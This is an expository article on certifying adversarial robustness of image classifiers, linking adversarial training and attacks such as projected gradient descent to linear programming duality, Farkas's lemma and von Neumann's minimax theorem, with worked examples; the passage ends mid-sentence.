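# Can linear programming duality certify the robustness of a learned model? Von Neumann's minimax argument and adversarial training

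## What does it mean to certify a model against an attacker?

A learned model is adversarially robust if small, deliberate changes to its input don't change its output. The best-studied case is image classification, where a change too slight for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A robustness certificate is a checkable proof that no change of a stated kind and size alters the model's prediction on a given input.

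Researchers often describe the contest between an attacker who changes inputs and a defender who picks the model as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value, an expected loss that the defender can guarantee not to exceed and the attacker can guarantee to reach. Linear programming duality, a later theory of paired optimisation problems, lets either player prove a bound on that value by writing down a strategy. Whether such a bound certifies a trained network depends on which quantity it constrains.

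A classifier takes an input, such as the list of pixel intensities in an image, computes a score for every class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Write $s_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$ on input $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The margin against a rival class $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = s_y(x) - s_j(x),$$

and the prediction is correct when the margin is positive against every rival.

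Linear classifiers give the simplest example of how tiny changes to an input can flip a prediction. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels, plus a constant, with weights $w$. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every pixel the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then falls by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) start from this classic result in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. For example, suppose a 28 by 28 image (784 pixels) has a margin of 0.5 and every weight has absolute value 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a tenth of the intensity scale, the margin drops by 0.784 to −0.284, so the prediction flips. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 with equal probability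 typically shifts the margin by only 0.028, so ordinary testing will almost never find the bad input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, that such perturbations are also easy to compute for deep models but rarely occur by chance.

The rule "each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$" is a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make to an input. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the maximum norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The inputs the attacker can reach form a box around $x$, called a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Common radii are 0.1 to 0.4 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual assumption is that the attacker knows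 the model's weights. The ball makes the attacker's power explicit, but it is a crude stand-in for "changes a person would not notice", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concedes. A proof about the ball does not cover a rotated image or a sticker over one corner.

With the threat model fixed, one can score a model on the worst version of each input. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly the model with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ with correct class $y$. The adversarial risk is

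$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the average because the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each input after seeing the model. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, $R(\theta)$ is the share of inputs on which at least one allowed perturbation produces an error, and $1 - R(\theta)$ is the model's robust accuracy.

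### Training against an attack

Adversarial training tries to make this risk small directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses. Over $n$ training examples the defender solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

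The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. If we could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small value would guarantee robustness on the training examples, because no allowed perturbation could produce a higher loss.

For a neural network, though, the loss is not a concave function of $\delta$. It can have many separate peaks inside the ball, and finding the highest is intractable in general. Adversarial training therefore settles for a search. The standard one is projected gradient descent, which (despite its name) climbs the loss:

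$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big).$$

The attacker starts from a random point in the ball. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and applies $\Pi_\varepsilon$, which cuts any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 inside a ball of radius 0.3. They then updated the weights as if the final perturbed image were an ordinary training example.

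Whatever perturbation $\hat\delta$ the search ends on, it is one member of the ball, and so

$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y) \le \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

An attack gives a lower bound on the model's worst-case loss. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust there.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how this goes wrong. Let the margin be

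$$m(\delta) = 0.3 + 0.2\max(0, \delta+1) - 3\max(0, \delta-0.6),$$

with $\delta$ anywhere between −1 and 1. At $\delta = 0$ the margin is 0.5 and slopes gently upwards to the right, so an attacker who follows the gradient in small steps goes left, stops at $\delta = -1$ with a margin of 0.3, and gives up. At $\delta = 1$ the margin is −0.5 and the prediction is wrong. Random restarts rescue the attacker here: a fifth of the interval leads to the bad end, and twenty independent starts would miss it about once in a hundred tries. But a bad region that took up a fifth of the range in each of ten coordinates would fill only a ten-millionth of the ball, and images have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

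The measured accuracy of real networks also depends on the attacker's effort. One of the MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 95.6% accuracy against an attack of one gradient step, 93.2% against 40 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. These results show only that the network's robust accuracy is at most 89.3%, but there is good reason to think it is not much lower. For several test images, the researchers restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

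Attack results are decent evidence about what gradient search can find. We can measure how much it misses on networks small enough for an exact solver, which for each image either finds a perturbation that fools the network or proves that none exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that for an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.1, projected gradient descent found an error of 9.03%, while the exact error was 9.74%. For a different network at radius 0.4, the attack found 39.22% and the exact error was 48.98%. The gap can therefore be negligible or nearly ten points, and we can't tell which from the attack's output alone.

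Training on a lower bound adds another hazard. As Raghunathan and colleagues point out, the objective is misleadingly low where the attack does badly, so training tends towards weights that make the attack fail but may leave the vulnerability in place. Something like this happened to several early defences. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, retested two defences that had each scored 75% against the original attacks, and reduced one score to below 10% and the other to zero. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, give the repeated breaking of new defences as their reason for wanting proofs.

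### What a certificate has to show

A proof has to cover the perturbations that nobody tried. For a labelled input $x$ it must establish

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m_j(x+\delta) > 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } j.$$

For the linear classifier above, the minimum margin under attack is the original margin minus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the input is certified if the result is positive. Computing the exact minimum is again infeasible for deep networks of ordinary size, but certification needs only a provable lower bound that is positive, which a dual solution to a suitable linear program can provide. If the bound is negative, the input stays undecided. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of certified methods, that the model may be vulnerable there or the bound may be too loose.

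The true worst-case loss is therefore at least the loss under attack and at most the certified loss, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states. For the MNIST network at radius 0.4, the attack showed that the error was at least 39.22%, the best earlier certificate guaranteed that it was at most 62.49%, and the true worst-case error was 48.98%. The certificate was further from the truth than the attack, but relying on it would have made someone too pessimistic, whereas relying on the attack would have led them to trust a network that was wrong more often than they believed.

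Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very far apart. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Melis and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a widely accepted standard. The network withstood it on 72.41% of images. A state-of-the-art verifier then failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, and the researchers recorded a certified accuracy of roughly zero. Ten images is a small sample, but the same thing happened with their adversarially trained networks on every other dataset and radius they tried. A second network, trained with provability in mind, withstood the attacks on 68.39% of images and earned certificates on 65.08%, so its robust accuracy is known to within about three points. The first network may well be more robust, but nobody has proved it.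 For this reason, Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A linear classifier with tiny margins is the opposite case, because it is trivial to certify but easy to fool.

A certificate also applies to only one network, one input and one threat model. For a new input $x$ with no label, it can establish only that the prediction stays constant across the ball, so a network that is wrong at $x$ can be provably wrong at every point nearby. On labelled test data, researchers count the inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. The share of such inputs, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

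### Three bounds on adversarial loss

"We have a bound on the adversarial loss" can mean three things, and the game-theoretic language makes them easy to confuse.

A certificate can be a bound on the value of the game, $V$, which is the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee by choosing any available model or picking one at random. A defender strategy that keeps the expected loss at or below $u$ whatever the attacker does proves the upper bound $V \le u$. An attacker strategy that inflicts an expected loss of at least $\ell$ whatever the defender picks proves the lower bound $V \ge \ell$. Determining $V$ takes both bounds. Mądry and colleagues use "value" differently, for the final training loss on the adversarial examples their attack found. That figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on $V$, because the attack may have missed the worst perturbations, which would make it too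 low, and training may have missed the best weights, which would make it too high.

One good attack strategy can give a lower bound $R(f) \ge b$ that holds for every classifier $f$. Suppose pixel intensities run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 0.5. Then the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give that grey image some label, and with ten equally common classes the label is wrong nine times in ten, whatever the architecture or training method. Mądry and colleagues used this example to challenge an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which had reported 70% accuracy at radius 0.7 after testing with only a single-step attack.

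The bound on one given network runs the other way. For fixed weights $\theta$ and a fixed input $x$ it states that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \le c(x),$$

an upper bound on a maximum, valid for every perturbation at once. This is what people usually mean by certifying a model. A bound on the loss and a proof about the prediction are closely related here. With the cross-entropy loss, $\log\big(1+\sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j(x)}\big)$, any $c(x)$ below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ forces every margin to stay positive across the ball.

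Averaged over the same data, and with the trained network among the defender's options, the quantities line up as

$$\max\{\,b,\; V,\; \hat R(\theta)\,\} \;\le\; R(\theta) \;\le\; \bar c(\theta),$$

where $\hat R(\theta)$ is the average loss under some attack and $\bar c(\theta)$ is the average of the certified bounds. Only the certificate sits on the right. It also bounds the game from above, because the defender could always choose that network. Nothing comparable holds in reverse: a game with a value of 0.05 is perfectly compatible with a trained network whose adversarial risk is 0.9. That network is simply a bad choice of strategy, and even a perfect solution of the game would not show that anyone had made it.

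## How does a zero-sum game become a pair of linear programs?

Suppose an attacker has two attacks, each a fixed rule for perturbing images, and a defender has two trained models. Suppose also that each model gets the following share of test images wrong under each attack.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attack 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

These numbers form the loss matrix $A$, whose entry $a_{ij}$ is the defender's loss when the attacker uses attack $i$ against model $j$. The attacker picks a row and the defender picks a column, each without seeing the other's choice.

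If each player has to settle on a single option, no pair of choices is stable. When the defender deploys Model 2, the attacker does best with Attack 2, but the defender would then do better with Model 1. Against Model 1, the attacker does best with Attack 1, which makes Model 2 the better choice again. The defender can guarantee a loss of at most 0.5 by deploying Model 2, and the attacker can guarantee a loss of at least 0.2 by using Attack 1, which leaves a gap of 0.3 between the two guarantees.

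Randomising closes it. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's options. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the attacker uses attack $i$ and $q_j$ for the probability that the defender deploys model $j$. The expected loss is then

$$p^\top A q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, a_{ij}\, q_j.$$

In the standard setting, a player may know the opponent's probabilities but not the option drawn. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2023) describes this setting in full.

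### The two programs

Suppose the defender has settled on $q$. The expected loss under attack $i$ is $(Aq)_i$. If the attacker mixes several attacks, the loss is a weighted average of these numbers, and an average can't exceed its largest term. The defender therefore only has to worry about the attacks one at a time. Let $v$ be a ceiling on all of them. The best mixed strategy solves

$$\text{minimise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Aq \le v\mathbf 1,\quad \mathbf 1^\top q = 1,\quad q \ge 0,$$

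where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and an inequality between vectors holds in every component. Everything here is linear in the unknowns $q$ and $v$, so this is a linear program. The attacker looks for the highest floor $u$ under the loss of every model:

$$\text{maximise } u \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top A \ge u\mathbf 1^\top,\quad \mathbf 1^\top p = 1,\quad p \ge 0.$$

In the example, the defender's loss is $0.2 + 0.4q_1$ under Attack 1 and $0.5 - 0.4q_1$ under Attack 2. The first rises with $q_1$ and the second falls, so the loss ceiling $v$ is lowest where they cross, at $q_1 = 0.375$ and $v = 0.35$. The attacker's loss floor $u$ is the smaller of $0.1 + 0.5p_1$ (Model 1) and $0.5 - 0.3p_1$ (Model 2). It is highest where these cross, at $p_1 = 0.5$, and $u$ is also 0.35 there.

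The guarantee of 0.35 holds only if the attacker cannot see which model was drawn. An attacker who could see the draw would use Attack 1 against Model 1 and Attack 2 against Model 2, which would raise the expected loss of the same mix to $0.375 \times 0.6 + 0.625 \times 0.5 \approx 0.54$. The defender would then do better to always deploy Model 2, with a worst-case loss of 0.5. The guarantee applies to the random choice between the models, and neither model alone has a worst-case loss as low as 0.35.

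### Why the two programs are dual

It is no accident that the two answers agree. Suppose we want to prove that the defender can't do better than 0.35, without solving the defender's program. The constraints are

$$v \ge 0.6q_1 + 0.2q_2, \qquad v \ge 0.1q_1 + 0.5q_2.$$

Adding half of each inequality gives $v \ge 0.35q_1 + 0.35q_2$, and because the probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ sum to 1, $v \ge 0.35$. This proves the bound, and the two weights of one half are the attacker's probabilities.

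The same argument works for any loss matrix. Multiplying the defender's constraint for each attack $i$ by a number $p_i \ge 0$, with the multipliers summing to 1, and adding the results gives $v \ge p^\top A q$. The right side is at least the smallest entry of $p^\top A$, so that entry is a lower bound on $v$. Finding the multipliers that make this bound as large as possible is the attacker's program. The attacker's program is therefore the dual of the defender's, and the attacker's mixed strategy is a list of multipliers for the defender's constraints. In the same way, multiplying the attacker's constraints by the entries of $q$ gives the defender's program.

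Weak duality takes one line. For any $(q, v)$ that satisfies the defender's constraints and any $(p, u)$ that satisfies the attacker's,

$$u = u\,\mathbf 1^\top q \;\le\; p^\top A q \;\le\; p^\top \mathbf 1\, v = v.$$

The first inequality uses the attacker's constraints and the second uses the defender's. Neither strategy has to be optimal.

Strong duality is the harder fact that the best $u$ and the best $v$ are equal. It is a theorem about linear programs in general. Take the pair

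$$\max\{\,r^\top z : Gz \le h,\ z \ge 0\,\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\{\,\lambda^\top h : \lambda^\top G \ge r^\top,\ \lambda \ge 0\,\},$$

where $G$ is any matrix and $r$ and $h$ are any vectors of matching length. A solution is feasible if it satisfies the constraints. Weak duality is again immediate, since $r^\top z \le \lambda^\top G z \le \lambda^\top h$. By strong duality, if both programs have feasible solutions, then both have optimal ones and the two optima are equal.

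Both game programs always have feasible solutions. Any probabilities will do, with $v$ set to the largest entry of $A$ and $u$ to the smallest. Strong duality therefore gives

$$\max_p \min_q\, p^\top A q \;=\; V \;=\; \min_q \max_p\, p^\top A q,$$

which is von Neumann's minimax theorem, with $V$ the value of the game.

The game programs contain an equation and a variable of unrestricted sign, while the general pair has neither. Strong duality covers that form too, but we can also rewrite the programs to fit the general pair. If every loss is positive, we can divide the defender's constraints by $v$ and write $z = q/v$. Minimising $v$ is then equivalent to maximising $\mathbf 1^\top z = 1/v$ subject to $Az \le \mathbf 1$ and $z \ge 0$, which has the required form. In the example, $z \approx (1.07, 1.79)$, with a sum of about 2.86, or $1/0.35$. If some losses are zero or negative, we can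 first make them all positive by adding the same constant to every entry. This raises the value by that constant and does not change the optimal strategies.

When the two bounds meet, both inequalities in the weak duality line are equalities, so an optimal attacker puts probability only on attacks that do the most damage against the optimal defender. In the example, a third attack with a loss of 0.30 against either model would also have a loss of 0.30 against the defender's optimal mix. This is less than 0.35, so the attacker would never use it and the value of the game would not change. This condition is called complementary slackness. Bludov (2026), in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, uses it in a new proof of strong duality. Weak duality shows that any pair of solutions that meets the condition is optimal, so the proof only needs to show that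 such a pair exists.

### What a strategy proves when it isn't optimal

In practice nobody may know the optimal strategies. Weak duality makes imperfect ones useful anyway.

Suppose the attacker uses Attack 1 with probability 0.4. Model 1 then loses $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.30$ and Model 2 loses $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.38$. However the defender chooses between the models, the expected loss is at least 0.30. Now suppose the defender mixes the models evenly. The expected loss is 0.40 under Attack 1 and 0.30 under Attack 2, so however the attacker chooses, it is at most 0.40. Hence

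$$0.30 \le V \le 0.40,$$

and nobody had to solve a linear program to find that out.

The lower bound came from the attacker's strategy and the upper bound from the defender's. But an attacker's strategy can't show that the defender is safe, because there may be a better attack, nor can a defender's strategy show that some amount of damage is unavoidable, since there may be a better defence.

The expected loss for a particular pair of strategies can be above or below the game's true value, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that value. The attacker and defender above produce an expected loss of 0.34, slightly below the true value. If the attacker used Attack 1 with probability 0.6 instead, the loss would be 0.36, slightly above it. To get a bound, one has to replace one of the two strategies with the best response to the other, and finding that best response is the hard part for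 neural networks.

For a finite matrix, though, checking a bound takes only one multiplication of the matrix by the strategy and a search for the largest or smallest entry of the result. The bound holds however the strategy was found, even if the strategy is not exactly optimal. A defender who rounds 0.375 up to 0.38 still has a valid guarantee, of 0.352 instead of 0.35. An algorithm that improves both strategies step by step can stop as soon as the two bounds are close enough.

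### Farkas's lemma

Could the defender in the example get the loss down to 0.34? That would require non-negative numbers $q_1$ and $q_2$ with

$$0.6q_1 + 0.2q_2 \le 0.34, \qquad 0.1q_1 + 0.5q_2 \le 0.34, \qquad -q_1 - q_2 \le -1.$$

(The last condition makes the probabilities sum to at least 1, which is all the argument needs.) If we multiply the three inequalities by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.35 and add them, the unknowns cancel and leave $0 \le -0.01$, which is false, so no such $q$ exists. Trying many values of $q$ and failing would not prove this, just as a failed attack on a network does not prove that the network is robust.

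Farkas's lemma, which Gyula Farkas published in 1902, guarantees that a proof of this kind is always available. For any matrix $G$ and vector $h$, exactly one of two things is true. Either some $z \ge 0$ satisfies $Gz \le h$, or some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

$$\lambda^\top G \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda^\top h < 0.$$

Both can't be true at once, because then $0 \le \lambda^\top G z \le \lambda^\top h < 0$. The lemma's main claim is that a suitable $\lambda$ exists whenever the inequalities have no solution, so infeasibility always has a short proof that anyone can check by multiplication. In the example, the first two entries of $\lambda$ are the attacker's optimal strategy and the third is the loss it guarantees. Proofs about neural networks can use vectors of the same kind.

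The lemma also yields strong duality, by an argument that von Stengel gives and that is short enough to follow here. Suppose both programs in the general pair have feasible solutions, and look for $z \ge 0$ and $\lambda \ge 0$ that satisfy all the constraints together with $\lambda^\top h \le r^\top z$. If there are none, Farkas's lemma supplies non-negative $\hat z$, $\hat\lambda$ and a number $t \ge 0$ with

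$$G\hat z \le t h, \qquad \hat\lambda^\top G \ge t r^\top, \qquad \hat\lambda^\top h < r^\top \hat z.$$

If $t$ is positive, dividing by it gives feasible solutions whose dual objective is below the primal one, which contradicts weak duality. If $t = 0$, then either $r^\top\hat z > 0$ or $\hat\lambda^\top h < 0$. In the first case, we can add any positive multiple of $\hat z$ to a feasible solution of the primal and it stays feasible, so the primal objective can be made arbitrarily large. This is impossible because any feasible solution of the dual bounds that objective from above. The same argument with the two programs swapped rules out the second case. The solutions we wanted must therefore exist, and by weak duality their objectives are equal.

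### From games to programs and back

Von Neumann did not have linear programs in mind when he proved the minimax theorem, which he presented in Göttingen in December 1926 and published in 1928. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, points out that the 1928 paper neither sets up a system of linear inequalities nor mentions fixed points, though later writers read both into it. Émile Borel had asked essentially the same question in the early 1920s. He proved the result for symmetric games with three and then five options, but expected it to fail for larger ones. Von Neumann remarked on the link with inequalities only in 1937, in a paper on a growing economy, and called it odd. Jean Ville gave the first algebraic proof in 1938. Oskar Morgenstern found Ville's proof by chance in a library, and it became the model for the one in the book he and von Neumann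 published in 1944.

In mid-1947 George Dantzig, mathematical adviser to the US Air Force comptroller, had reduced the scheduling of training and supplies to what we now call a linear program. On 3 October 1947 he took the problem to von Neumann in Princeton. Dantzig (1981) recalls in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that von Neumann grew impatient with the preamble, so Dantzig put the bare problem on the blackboard in under a minute. Von Neumann said "Oh that!" and lectured for an hour and a half. He conjectured that Dantzig's problem was equivalent to the problem of solving games, and explained that he was carrying over the theory he had developed for games. Dantzig heard about duality and Farkas's lemma for the first time that afternoon. He wrote up a proof of duality for his Pentagon office in January 1948 but never published it, because he regarded the result as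 von Neumann's. Albert Tucker, Harold Kuhn and David Gale were credited with the first published proof.

Equivalence has two directions. Getting from a game to a pair of linear programs is the easy one. For the other, Dantzig proposed in 1951 to turn any pair of linear programs into a game with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & G & -h \\ -G^\top & 0 & r \\ h^\top & -r^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the players only flips the signs of the payoffs, so the game is symmetric and its value is zero. An optimal strategy splits into three parts, $(\lambda, z, t)$, where $t$ is the probability of the last option. If $t > 0$, then $z/t$ and $\lambda/t$ are optimal for the two programs. If $\lambda^\top h < r^\top z$, at least one program has no feasible solution. If $t = 0$ and $\lambda^\top h = r^\top z$, the strategy is uninformative.

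von Stengel has a tiny example. Maximise $z_2$ subject to $z_2 \le 1$, with a second variable $z_1 \ge 0$ that appears nowhere else. The optimum is plainly 1. In Dantzig's game, however, the row and column for $z_1$ consist entirely of zeros, so it is optimal for both players to choose that option every time. They then have $t = 0$, and the solution $z_2 = 1$ is nowhere to be found in their strategies. Nudging the problem to avoid the coincidence doesn't help in general. If the objective becomes $z_2$ plus a tiny positive multiple of $z_1$, the program has no finite optimum at all.

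Dantzig mentioned the gap in 1951 and again in his 1963 textbook. Later accounts tended to ignore it or fill it with Farkas's lemma. In *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*, Adler (2013) objected that using Farkas's lemma is circular if the aim is to derive strong duality from the minimax theorem, since the lemma proves strong duality on its own. He offered two repairs. One forces $t$ to be positive by capping the sum of the variables at a number large enough not to affect the answer. The other calls a game solver repeatedly and eliminates some variables each time the answer is uninformative. He also derived strong duality from the minimax theorem through a separate series of lemmas.

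Brooks and Reny (2023), in *A canonical game*, observed that Adler needed strong duality to show that his game solves linear programs. They constructed a different game in which every equilibrium yields either a pair of optimal solutions or a proof that no such pair exists. Strong duality follows immediately. Von Stengel (2024) got a similar result by adding one row to Dantzig's matrix, with ones everywhere except for a large negative number $-M$ in the last column. In the small example, $M = 3$ is large enough. A column player who always chooses the $z_1$ option now loses 1 in the new row, so that strategy is no longer optimal. Equal probabilities on $\lambda$, $z_2$ and the last option are optimal, and dividing by $t = 1/3$ recovers $z_2 = 1$.

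In Dantzig's game and in these repairs, each player has to handle both programs at once, which suits a contest between an attacker and a defender poorly. Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024) make this complaint in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem to Zero-Sum Games*. For programs in which every entry of $r$ and $h$ is positive, they use a rescaled $G$ as the game matrix, so that each player solves one program and the value of the game is the reciprocal of the program's optimum. This is the relation between 0.35 and 2.86 above, applied in reverse. *On the equivalence of semidefinite programming and zero-sum semidefinite games* (Elliott, Ickstadt and colleagues, 2026) extends the repairs beyond linear programs by adapting von Stengel's matrix to semidefinite programs, in which the unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. It has to exclude some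 cases, because strong duality can fail for semidefinite programs even when the primal and dual both have feasible solutions.

Brooks and Reny are explicit that these flaws affect only the reduction from linear programs to games, not the one from games to linear programs. The defender's and attacker's programs always have feasible solutions, their optima lie between the smallest and largest losses in the matrix, and strong duality follows from Farkas's lemma without Dantzig's game. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (Dimou, 2023) shows that the direction from games to programs also holds for many games with infinitely many strategies, though there the converse holds only "almost always". The bracket from 0.30 to 0.40 needs only weak duality. The gap would matter if we wanted to solve a linear program about a network with an algorithm for games. With Dantzig's original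 matrix, that algorithm could return an optimal strategy with $t = 0$, which would not answer the question about the network.

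## What does the dual of the attacker-defender game certify?

The game in the last section had two attacks and two models. A real attacker can choose any perturbation in the ball, separately for each input, and a real defender can choose any weights for a network. A bound proved for a short list of attacks and models only partly carries over to that larger game. A dataset of three points on a line shows which part does.

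### Three points on a line

The example comes from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021). Half of the data is at 0 with label −1. A quarter is at −1 and a quarter at +1, both with label +1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers: $f_1$ predicts +1 to the left of −1/2 and −1 elsewhere, while $f_2$ predicts +1 to the right of 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. With no attacker, each classifier is wrong on one of the outer points, so its error is 1/4.

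An attacker can make both classifiers wrong on every point, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. Against $f_1$, the attacker moves the middle point to −1, where $f_1$ predicts +1, and both outer points to 0, where $f_1$ predicts −1. The mirror image of this attack works against $f_2$.

Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each prediction to decide which classifier to use. The outer points are still misclassified, because the attacker can move them to 0, where both classifiers predict −1. These points contribute 1/2 to the risk. Moving the middle point to −1 fools only $f_1$, moving it to +1 fools only $f_2$, and no position fools both. The attack on this half of the data therefore succeeds half the time and contributes 1/4. The mixture has an adversarial risk of 3/4, while each classifier alone has a risk of 1.

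To write this as a matrix game, we name two attacks. "Left" moves the middle point to −1, and "Right" moves it to +1. Both also move the outer points to 0.

| | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right | 1/2 | 1 |

If the defender uses $f_1$ with probability $q$, a ceiling $v$ on the loss has to satisfy

$$v \ge q + \tfrac12(1-q), \qquad v \ge \tfrac12 q + (1-q).$$

Multiplying each inequality by 1/2 and adding them gives $v \ge 3/4$. As before, the multipliers are the attacker's probabilities. An attacker who tosses a fair coin to choose between Left and Right gives either classifier an expected loss of 3/4. The value of this game is 3/4. If neither player randomises, the defender can't guarantee a loss below 1, and an attacker who commits first can't guarantee a loss above 1/2.

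### Missing attacks and missing models

Suppose the person who lists the attacks forgets that the outer points can move. Left and Right now move only the middle point. $f_1$ loses 1/2 on the middle point under Left, plus the 1/4 it always loses at +1. Under Right it loses only that 1/4. The matrix becomes

| | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left, outer points fixed | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Right, outer points fixed | 1/4 | 3/4 |

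The linear program has an optimum of 1/2, again at the even mixture. The primal and dual are both solved exactly, with no duality gap, yet the mixture's true adversarial risk is still 3/4. The guarantee of 1/2 holds against the attacks in the table but not against the attacker in the threat model. A gradient search that overlooks some perturbations causes the same error, which cannot be detected from the program's solution.

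The attacker's half of the answer is still valid despite the omission. Choosing between the two weaker attacks with equal probability causes an expected loss of 1/2 for either classifier, and the attacker can still do that when more attacks are available. The bound $V \ge 1/2$ therefore holds, although it is loose.

If we restore the missing attacks and give the defender a third classifier, $f_3$, which always predicts +1, the value of the game falls to 1/2. $f_3$ is wrong on the middle point and right on the outer ones wherever they move, so its risk is 1/2 with or without an attacker, and the defender can use it every time. The value can't be lower, because each of the three classifiers has a loss of at least 1/2 under Left. Under the attacker's coin toss, $f_1$ and $f_2$ still have a loss of 3/4 each, but $f_3$ has a loss of only 1/2, so the earlier lower bound of 3/4 applies only to mixtures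 of $f_1$ and $f_2$. The defender's upper bound of 3/4 remains valid this time, since the even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ still has that risk, but $f_3$ is now a better choice.

So a defender's bound needs a complete list of attacks, and an attacker's bound needs a complete list of models. ($f_3$ is a useless classifier that ignores its input. It wins here because the attacker can move all the data to the same point, as in the grey-image example.)

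### Every perturbation and every model

If we extend the lists to include everything, the minimax theorem for finite matrices no longer applies directly. Whether the two players' guarantees are still equal then depends on what the players are allowed to do.

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied the game in which neither player randomises. They assumed two classes and data that can occur anywhere in the input space with either label. The defender picks a classifier given by the sign of a continuous function. The attacker picks a rule that moves each point by at most $\varepsilon$, depending on its label, and incurs a small penalty equal to a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 times either the share of points moved or the average distance moved. Under these assumptions the game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of choices, at least one player would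 do better by switching.

The proof for the first kind of penalty considers any classifier and the strip just inside its positive region, within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Points with label +1 in the strip are classified correctly and within reach of the boundary, so the best attack moves them across. Points with label −1 in the strip are already misclassified, so the attacker leaves them alone to avoid the penalty. After the attack, the strip contains only points with label −1. The defender would then rather predict −1 there, which means choosing a different classifier, and the same argument applies to that classifier.

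The penalty matters a great deal. Pinot and colleagues give an example with no penalty, in which the two classes follow bell curves on a line and the attacker pushes every point the full distance towards the boundary. The curves move closer together, but the best boundary stays where it was, and neither player has a reason to change. They regard this equilibrium as pathological because the attacker wastes effort on points that were already misclassified or that it cannot push across the boundary. But someone who only wants to know the worst case inside the ball may not care about wasted effort, and the theorem is less relevant to them.

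They also conclude that an attack designed without knowledge of the classifier always does strictly less damage than one tailored to it, but the lack of an equilibrium does not by itself prove this. An equilibrium exists if both players can attain their optimal guarantees and the guarantees are equal, so its absence means either that the guarantees differ or that at least one player can only approach its optimum.

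Meunier and colleagues let both players randomise and drop the penalty. The defender chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over weights $\theta$. The attacker chooses a perturbed data distribution $Q$, which can be anything obtained from the original distribution $P$ by moving each point at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label. The attacker can also split a point, as the coin toss above split the middle one. Write $\mathcal A_\varepsilon(P)$ for the set of all such $Q$. Their theorem is

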